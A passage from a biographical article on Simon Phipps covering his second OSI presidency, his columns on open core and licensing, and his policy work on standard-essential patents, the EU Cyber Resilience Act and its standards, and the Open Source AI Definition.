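Phipps gave up the presidency in May 2015, a year before term limits would take him off the board, so that his successor could start while he was still there. In the OSI's *Handing On The Baton*, he wrote that the OSI now had affiliates, individual members, corporate sponsors and a full-time general manager, Patrick Masson. It had also begun holding funds for OpenHatch, a project that helped newcomers to open source, and was backing a university curriculum. Its annual report, which LWN quoted, said his presidency would be remembered for turning the OSI into "a member-led organization". The board unanimously elected Allison Randal to succeed him.

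### Second presidency

After the year off required by term limits, Phipps was elected to the board by the affiliates, under the system he had helped to build, with effect from 1 April 2017 (Meshed Insights, 2017). In September Randal stepped down early because she had a growing workload and was about to start a PhD, and the board elected Phipps president by nine votes to none. Hall (2017), in *Simon Phipps Returns to President Role at Open Source Initiative*, dated his first presidency from 2010, but that was the year he became a director. She also reported an uproar that week over the news that Microsoft had joined the OSI.

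Money was the more pressing problem. In August 2017 the OSI took in $657 and spent $14,478, mostly on payroll. According to the September minutes, it had $56,307 left in assets, less than four months' spending at that rate, though some sponsors had yet to pay. It had $184,376 by the end of May 2018 and about $330,000 by the end of the year, including about $66,000 for ClearlyDefined, a project that collects licence information about open source packages. Phipps was president during the recovery, but the treasurer, Josh Simmons, attributed the growth to a development director's fundraising and to the OSI's work on standards.

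The new money came mainly from companies. In May 2018 membership fees brought in $600 and contributions $50,768, according to the minutes of that spring's meeting. Corporate sponsors paid for most of what the OSI did but had no votes, unlike the individual members, whose fees covered very little. The board saw its dependence on sponsors as a risk and set a reserve of $50,000. That autumn, according to the OSI's *2018 Fall Face to Face Minutes*, it discussed asking the largest companies for $50,000 or $100,000 each.

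At the spring meeting, the directors also re-elected Phipps, by eleven votes to none, and tried to make the OSI less dependent on its president. They set up a committee of officers to handle business between meetings and let the president delegate duties to a vice president.

Licence approval, the OSI's original job, was also becoming harder. MongoDB, a database company, had submitted the Server Side Public License, which would require anyone selling the database as an online service to publish the code of the whole service. Supporters saw this as copyleft for the cloud, while opponents thought the requirement was so heavy that it amounted to a ban. In January 2019, according to that month's minutes, the board postponed its decision to allow another 30 days of discussion and adopted a formal process for reviewing licences. MongoDB later withdrew the licence.

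Phipps stepped down as president in 2019, at the board's New York meeting for new directors, and Molly de Blanc succeeded him. He wrote in the OSI's *OSI Board Evolution* (2019) that the organization had by then more than 60 affiliates and around 30 sponsors. He stayed on as secretary and left the board in early 2020 to take the staff post in standards.

He also wrote that the board was now "elected rather than selected", although through an indirect mechanism that made Californian regulation easier to manage. Members outside the board vote, but the sitting directors formally appoint the winners and can set the vote aside. This has since proved to be a weakness. In 2025 the OSI excluded three candidates who had not signed a board agreement, after members had voted but before the votes were counted, and refused calls to publish the full results. In January 2026 it announced that the directors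 had suspended that year's elections while they redesigned the process.

### The columns

Phipps blogged at webmink.com throughout these years and pointed readers there to his columns elsewhere. He was writing for ComputerworldUK by June 2010 and still was in August 2012, when he also had a regular column at InfoWorld (Phipps, 2012). According to TWiT's biography, he also wrote for Linux Voice, a British magazine that launched in 2014.

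Some of the columns drew on his time at Sun. In November 2012 he argued that download counts prove only that people download things, and that companies quote them to distract from less welcome facts (Phipps, 2012). Other columns covered policy, such as an October 2012 piece on academic research into patent trolls, firms that make money by demanding payment for patents they don't use.

His best-known target was "open core", a business model in which a company publishes a basic program as open source and sells closed additions to it. Mårten Mickos, the former head of MySQL, had just taken over Eucalyptus, which sold cloud software this way. Phipps attacked the model on 29 June 2010 in *Open Core Bad For Software Freedom*, and *Open Core Is Bad For You* gives his argument in full. He called the model "bait-and-switch" because a business can use the open part freely but usually needs the closed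 additions, which only one company sells, for serious use. If the price goes up, he wrote, the customer can't hire another supplier or do the work itself, and if it stops paying, it may lose the right to use the full version.

Mickos replied the next day that an open source company needs an "unfair advantage" over its competitors to succeed commercially (Mickos, 2010). He had also claimed that Apache's founders invented open core. Phipps asked Apache's president, Justin Erenkrantz, about this claim. Erenkrantz answered that companies do build products on Apache's software, but that the open version has to be able to stand on its own.

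Erenkrantz's test is more useful than Phipps's general condemnation, because some open cores pass it. Phipps's main example of failure, the business software company Compiere, is also weaker than he suggested. Its founder said the company had misjudged the balance between open and closed parts, but he also blamed poor sales and marketing and still believed in commercial open source. Phipps also had a stake in the argument, since ForgeRock was promoting itself as a reliable steward of open source software.

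He was also wary of the agreements that some companies ask outside programmers to sign. In January 2016 the chief technology officer of Chef Software said that his company asked contributors to sign a separate licence agreement because the Apache licence required one. Meshed Insights (2016) replied that it doesn't. The Apache licence already covers contributions, and a separate agreement can give the company extra rights, including the right to release everyone's work later on different terms. When the search software company Elastic dropped its open source licence, Phipps's firm concluded that start-ups which collect rights this way will eventually abandon software freedom.

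### Permission in advance

These columns drew on a theory of why open source works, which Phipps set out most fully in his interview with Intel and in Meshed Insights' *Policy Distractions*. He argued that the important feature of an open source licence is that it gives permission in advance. Before open source, a programmer who wanted to try a product had to start with the purchasing department and a sales demonstration, whereas an open source licence lets her start using it right away.

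This produces what he calls the network effect. Many people adopt the software because they can do so without much thought, and some of them improve it, which attracts more people. They often use it in ways its authors never imagined. Someone might put a scheduling algorithm from a business product into a game, for example. If the licence limits the field of use, she first has to find out whether a game is allowed, perhaps by asking her manager or a lawyer, and most people will choose something else instead. Phipps told Intel that a project with such limits may be "ethically pure", but no one will ever hear about it.

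Open source licences also carry obligations, and Phipps explains why these don't do the same damage by distinguishing conditions from restrictions. The GPL's copyleft is a condition, because anyone can meet it by sharing their changes, whatever they use the program for. A ban on military use is a restriction, because an army can comply only by not using the program. On this view, "all open source licenses are permissive", although programmers normally use "permissive" only for licences without copyleft. He accepts that conditions can add up to a restriction, such as when terms are so hard for a cloud service to meet that it can't use the software, which was the complaint about MongoDB's licence. He writes that the Open Source Definition offers little help in drawing that line, and that the OSI needs to do more work on it.

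The case for ethical limits begins with the author's responsibility. A programmer who publishes a face recognition library as open source has already given the police permission to track dissidents with it. Copyright is her only legal power over what others do with the code, and under the Open Source Definition she has to give up that power before she knows who they are. For authors who don't want to give it up, the programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke published the Hippocratic License in 2019, which forbids uses that violate human rights. Such an author may be happy to have fewer users, so the warning about adoption doesn't address her concern.

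Phipps's premises also help her case. He told Intel that licences can't restrain dictatorships, which typically act with legally obtained materials. But if dictatorships buy from suppliers who obey the law, a ban in the licence could bind those suppliers. And if corporate lawyers do reject software with awkward restrictions, the ban would work on the companies she wants to stop.

Restrictive licences also have a commercial case, because a company may pay for nearly all of a program's development and then lose its customers to a cloud provider selling the same code. Fair Source, an initiative from Chad Whitacre and the software company Sentry, offers licences that protect such companies' business models. If a licence forbade only competition with the developer, most users would notice little difference. Phipps objects that calling restricted software "open source" is false advertising, but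 Fair Source's promoters avoid the term, and Willison, a programmer who writes about licensing, credits them for that.

The best defence of Phipps's position is that programmers rarely use one component at a time. A modern product may contain hundreds, and if each author had forbidden different uses, someone would have to check the product against every list, and do so again for each new customer. Limits would therefore do the most harm to small, reusable pieces of code, and much less to finished products that customers install and run. Phipps doesn't make this distinction, and he offers no adoption figures to support his claim. MongoDB and Elastic don't test the claim either, because both won their users under open source licences before adding limits. He would rather pursue ethical aims through incentives than rules, but he admitted to Intel that he did not yet know how to put this in concrete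 terms.

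## Standards and EU policy work for the OSI, since 2020

As the OSI's standards director, Phipps took his argument for permission in advance and applied it to patents. A company that helps write a technical standard may own a "standard-essential" patent, which covers a method that the standard requires. Standards bodies usually ask the owner to promise licences on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" (FRAND) terms. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), best known for mobile phone standards, has this rule but doesn't define FRAND. Patent owners and product makers negotiate the price in private and go to court if they can't agree.

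In April 2022 Phipps used the OSI blog to urge open source developers to respond to a European Commission consultation on these patents. The next month, in a post about the OSI's own response, he complained that developers needed a licence from the world's largest companies to implement some supposedly "open" standards, including some that regulations require.

### Why a royalty per copy doesn't fit

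Suppose a programmer writes a video player that follows a standard, and the standard includes someone else's patented compression method. Her open source licence lets everyone copy her code, but she can't give them permission to use the patent. If the patent's owner wants 20 cents a copy, she can't work out what she owes, because people may copy the player without telling her. She also can't make them pay for their copies and still call the licence open source.

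Paying for her own copies wouldn't be enough either. Anyone who improves the player and publishes the result needs a separate patent licence, and so does anyone who passes that version on. If the player includes other people's GPL code, she may not be able to distribute it at all, because the GPL forbids distribution when a patent licence would stop recipients from passing on copies without royalties.

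Phipps also described a practical obstacle in *Why Open Source should be exempt from Standard-Essential Patents*, which the OSI published in March 2023. Patent owners tend to demand a non-disclosure agreement before they discuss terms. A company can restrict the information to a few employees, but a project that works in public can't, so many projects refuse to sign and avoid the standard instead.

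His argument is weaker for devices. A phone maker can count its sales and pay a royalty on each phone, even if the phones run open source software. Patent owners can therefore argue that the two licences are compatible, because the open source licence covers copyright and the FRAND licence covers patents. In Meshed Insights' *The Future Of Innovation Has Patent-Free Standards* (2022), Phipps called legal compatibility "the wrong lens", because developers won't collaborate without a level playing field. The phone maker's payment covers only its own phones, and a developer who reuses the code elsewhere may still owe money.

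Despite the title of his March 2023 post, Phipps accepted that royalties could be a fair compromise when companies spend years on research for a market that doesn't exist yet. But some standards only harmonise products already on sale, whose makers have usually recovered their research costs. Bodies such as the World Wide Web Consortium often waive royalties on these. He wanted every standards body to ask contributors at the start which approach suited the new standard, and to waive royalties by default. According to the OSI's summary of his posts, he also welcomed the Commission's decision not to open a full antitrust investigation into the Alliance for Open Media, which licenses its video formats without royalties.

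### The failed patent regulation

Patent owners say that the users of a standard abuse the system too. Dasgupta and Teece (2023) describe "hold-out", in which a company uses a patented method and refuses to pay. The company gains by waiting if the worst a court can do years later is order it to pay the FRAND royalty it would have owed anyway. They suggest adding the cost of the delay to the royalty and making it easier to get injunctions, which can stop a company from selling its product. In its *Comments Regarding the Draft EU Regulation on Standard Essential Patents*, the International Center for Law & Economics found no evidence of a market failure that would justify new rules.

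In the OSI's *Fixing a gap in the SEP regulation*, Phipps wrote that standards come without a list of the patents they require. Because negotiations are secret, a small company can't tell whether it has been offered the same terms as others, and it won't know the total cost until it has negotiated with every patent owner. Large companies often avoid the problem by licensing their patents to each other.

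A dispute between Samsung and the Chinese phone maker ZTE supports his argument about cost. In spring 2026, courts in England, Germany and China ruled on the same licence within two days of each other. According to WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026), the English judge decided that Samsung owed $392 million, while the Munich court would have set $640 million. The English and Munich courts disagreed on whether any earlier licence was a fair comparison and on which patents Samsung had already paid for. A start-up could hardly predict the price of a licence when expert courts differed so widely.

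The Commission had proposed a regulation in April 2023 to make these costs clearer. The European Parliament's *Standard essential patents (SEP) regulation* lists its main measures: a public register of patents, checks on whether they were essential, expert opinions on the total royalty for a standard, and conciliation to help the parties avoid court. The OSI broadly welcomed the proposal, although it would not have removed the royalties that Phipps saw as the obstacle for open source.

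Phipps also found a loophole that would let a patent owner wait until the industry had adopted a standard before registering, and lose only the royalties from before registration. By then, companies would have products on sale and little choice but to pay. He preferred to bar royalties on late-registered patents altogether, but expected large patent owners to block that. The OSI therefore proposed a waiting period instead, which he thought should last at least two years.

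Opponents objected to the register and the compulsory conciliation. *The Proposed EU Regulation for Standard Essential Patents*, a paper from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, argued that registration would burden inventors and do little to settle disputes, and that conciliation would delay inventors' access to the courts. Parliament backed the proposal in February 2024 by 454 votes to 83, but the member states' governments never agreed on a position.

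The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, and formally withdrew it that October. In November Parliament voted 334 to 294 to challenge the withdrawal at the EU Court of Justice (Euronews, 2025). ip fray's *CJEU publishes European Parliament’s suit against European Commission’s decision* (2026) predicted no ruling before 2027 and pointed out that the governments would have to agree even if Parliament won. Britain has also decided against several similar measures. C4IP (2026), an American group that supports strong patent rights, welcomed that decision in October.

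### The Cyber Resilience Act

Phipps had more success with the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which sets security requirements for hardware and software products sold in the EU. Manufacturers must build their products securely, fix vulnerabilities and attach the CE mark, which companies already use to declare that toys and electrical goods meet EU rules. The Commission's 2022 draft included an exception for non-commercial open source software, but only in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a law but create no rights or duties themselves.

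Phipps published his warning on 24 January 2023 in the OSI's *What is the Cyber Resilience Act and why it's dangerous*. He wanted the open source exception in an article of the law, with "shall" instead of "should". He also objected to using "non-commercial" as the test. A company may build a volunteer's free library into a product, and the volunteer neither controls that use nor earns anything from it. The OSI asked the EU to exempt all activity before commercial deployment and to make only those who profit directly from deployment responsible for the CE mark.

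In March Phipps complained that the Commission had consulted no open source communities when it assessed the law's likely effects. According to the OSI's *Why the European Commission must consult the Open Source communities*, officials said at the FOSDEM conference that the community was responsible for finding out about their work and responding to published consultations. But the Commission had made a special effort to reach small businesses when few of them responded. Phipps wanted the same for charities such as the OSI, Apache and Eclipse, and argued that companies with lobbyists in Brussels could not represent volunteers.

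Another campaigner, Stéfane Fermigier, who represented French and European associations of open source businesses, described the same problem in *Open Source in Europe* (2024). He wrote that the Commission's own open source office held a workshop in Brussels in December 2022, and none of the officials drafting the CRA came. Open letters and requests for meetings achieved little.

Phipps wanted the Cyber Resilience Act to exempt the development of software in the open, since the law already left out development in private. He did not want to exempt every open source product. In the OSI's *Diverse Open Source uses highlight need for precision in Cyber Resilience Act*, he wrote that this would invite "openwashing", in which a company calls its product open source to escape the rules. Under his approach, a company selling a router full of open source code would have to secure it, but the people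 who had published that code would not. In *The best / shortest CRA response*, sent on 7 September, Garnett (2023) recommended the post to a mailing list of open source mapping developers as the one to read.

### What changed in the law

The EU institutions agreed on a new text of the Cyber Resilience Act on 1 December 2023. berthub.eu's *EU CRA and the Open Source Ecosystem*, which had criticised the earlier version, said the deal appeared to have "substantially addressed" its concerns. The new text improved the exclusion for open source projects and created a category of "open source software steward" for organisations, such as foundations, that support software without selling it. Stewards have much lighter duties than manufacturers. Vilas Gomez (2026), in *The EU Cyber Resilience Act and Software Standards*, writes that stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, report vulnerabilities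 that attackers are known to be exploiting, and encourage people to share information about vulnerabilities.

In the OSI's *The European regulators listened to the Open Source communities!*, Phipps wrote that the text "mitigated pretty much all the risks" the OSI had identified to developers and foundations. He added that the EU had accepted and implemented the OSI's recommendation. That is nearly right, but the OSI had asked the EU to exempt all activity before commercial deployment, and stewards have some duties even if they never deploy anything commercially.

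He also reported Debian's worry about "digital artisans", people who use open source software in very small businesses. They would need guidance from the Commission on when they were "making available on the market" a product that needed a CE mark. He warned that developers and foundations couldn't keep up the effort they had made in 2023.

Many others had pressed for these changes. The Eclipse Foundation and eleven other organisations sent an open letter, which is presented in the foundation's *Open Source and the Cyber Resilience Act*. In *Save Open Source*, van Gulik, Apache's vice president for public affairs, explained the law's flaws and how to get them changed. The Drupal Association wrote to legislators jointly with the organisations behind Joomla, TYPO3 and WordPress, which, like Drupal, are systems for building websites. OpenForum Europe, a Brussels policy group, coordinated regular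 meetings between campaigners. Jordan Maris, who later joined the Open Source Initiative as an analyst, worked on the law as a parliamentary assistant. Phipps was a prominent member of this campaign, but nothing shows that he was responsible for any particular change.

The law also gained a definition of free and open source software, in article 3(48). Phipps cited it in the OSI's *Openly Shared* as article 2(48), its number in the text at the time. The definition requires the source code to be "openly shared", which the Open Source Definition does not. Under the GPL, for example, a company may give the source code only to customers who receive the program, as long as those customers are free to publish it.

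Phipps, a critic of open core, welcomed the stricter wording. His post named Red Hat and his former employer, ForgeRock, as companies whose practices the wording could complicate. He left both names out of his update, Meshed Insights' *The CRA's Impetus To Openness* (2025), and added that companies that withhold source code can't use the lighter rules for stewards.

### How a standard helps a company comply

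The CRA sets out what manufacturers must achieve but leaves the technical details to standards. The Commission asked for 41 of them from the three bodies that may write European standards: ETSI, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC. The OSI's *Help us improve the EU Cyber Resilience Act Standards!* explains that "horizontal" standards set general principles for all products, while "vertical" ones add rules for riskier types, such as password managers.

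The SFSCON slide deck *Contributing to CRA Standardization* (2025) uses a sample from the network interface standard to show how a vertical standard works. The manufacturer first rates how open the attached network is to the public. Unless the network is private, the manufacturer must check all the product's software for listed memory errors with a source code analysis tool.

A company selling a password manager would use the standard for password managers in the same way. It would find the use case closest to its product, rate the risks, apply the measures listed for them and keep the test results. If the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They can challenge this "presumption of conformity" only with evidence that something is wrong. Without the standard, the company would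 face a much more burdensome assessment. Volunteers who publish a password manager without selling it don't have to follow the standard, although companies that use their code may ask them for help in meeting it.

Phipps returned to patents in the OSI's *Standards and the presumption of conformity*, published in December 2024. He argued that everyone should be able to comply with the law without first negotiating a private licence. Companies may legally comply with the CRA without using the standards, but he thought almost none could realistically do so. He wanted the EU to accept harmonised standards only if contributors waived all restrictions on the use of their patents. The principle is strong, but he gave no example of a patent that a CRA standard would require, so the size of the problem is unclear.

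### Joining the standards bodies

In 2023 Phipps described CEN, CENELEC and ETSI as "corporate-controlled, patent-loving and expensive to engage" in the OSI's *Another issue with the Cyber Resilience Act*. National standards organisations largely control CEN and CENELEC, while ETSI's members, mostly telecoms companies, control it directly and pay high fees. Phipps asked the EU to make all three bodies consult open source communities.

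According to the OSI's *CRA standards request draft published*, the European Commission's 2024 draft request for standards under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) was the first such request to mention open source developers and users expressly. It required the standards bodies to plan for the open source community's participation and prove that they had made it possible. NLnet Labs' *Tracking CRA implementation for Free and Open Source Software and its Stewards* called this promising but warned that it would not be easy.

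Phipps then took a post at one of the bodies he had criticised. On 16 September 2025 ETSI (2025) announced that he had been elected as one of two vice-chairs of its working group on CRA standards. Sandra Feliciano, of the Polytechnic of Porto, was elected chair. The group was responsible for vertical standards for nearly 20 product families. On 12 December he chaired a joint plenary of ETSI, CEN and CENELEC in Sophia Antipolis, one of nine standards meetings at which he represented the OSI that year.

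The OSI's *2025 Annual Report* says that Phipps's election as vice-chair satisfied the Commission's requirement to consult open source communities. One vice-chair can't meet that requirement alone, and other groups were involved. Vilas Gomez notes that the Eclipse Foundation was also an ETSI member and ran a working group on complying with the CRA, and that Linux Foundation Europe had a cooperation agreement with ETSI. Beyond Phipps's role, the OSI arranged with ETSI to send open source experts to the CRA groups and sponsored experts from several communities. It found access to CEN and CENELEC "more difficult" and planned to tell the Commission about its experience.

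In 2025 the OSI spent $377,735 on policy and standards, which was 59.9 per cent of its programme spending and about a third of all its spending. The figure includes policy work in the United States. The OSI's revenue fell from $1.09 million to $667,000 that year, and it ran a deficit of $462,000. According to the report, the board chose to spend its reserves, partly on policy and standards. The OSI ended the year with $432,000 in cash, which is too little to cover another deficit of that size.

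Phipps and Maris gave a ten-minute talk at FOSDEM in 2026, *Participating in Standardisation around the CRA*, on how to join the work. ETSI released final drafts of 17 vertical standards on 13 August, including those for password managers, browsers and operating systems. Poireault (2026) reported in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* that the public comment periods would end between mid-September and mid-November, and that ETSI's final versions were due by December.

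The first finished CRA standard came from CEN and CENELEC, where the OSI had found it harder to take part. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates its publication to 18 November 2026. The standard sets general principles for managing security from a product's design to the end of its support. The announcement doesn't mention a citation in the Official Journal, so it is not clear whether the standard gives a presumption of conformity yet. The CRA takes full effect in December 2027.

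### The Open Source AI Definition

The OSI published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It requires developers to release a model's parameters, the code used to train and run it, and detailed information about the training data, but not necessarily the data itself. The main objection is that nobody can fully study or rebuild a model without its data. Defenders answer that privacy and copyright law often prevent developers from releasing it. The OSI's annual report doesn't connect Phipps with the definition. He gave a talk called "Regulation, AI and the State of Software Freedom in Europe" at SFSCON, a conference in Bolzano, in 2023. In June 2024 he introduced a panel on software regulation where another speaker, Camille Moulin, criticised the EU's AI Act for leaving "open source AI" undefined. Phipps wrote in a footnote to his post on the CRA's definition that the AI Act's description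 of open source in recital 102 fits "virtually no OSI-approved licenses".
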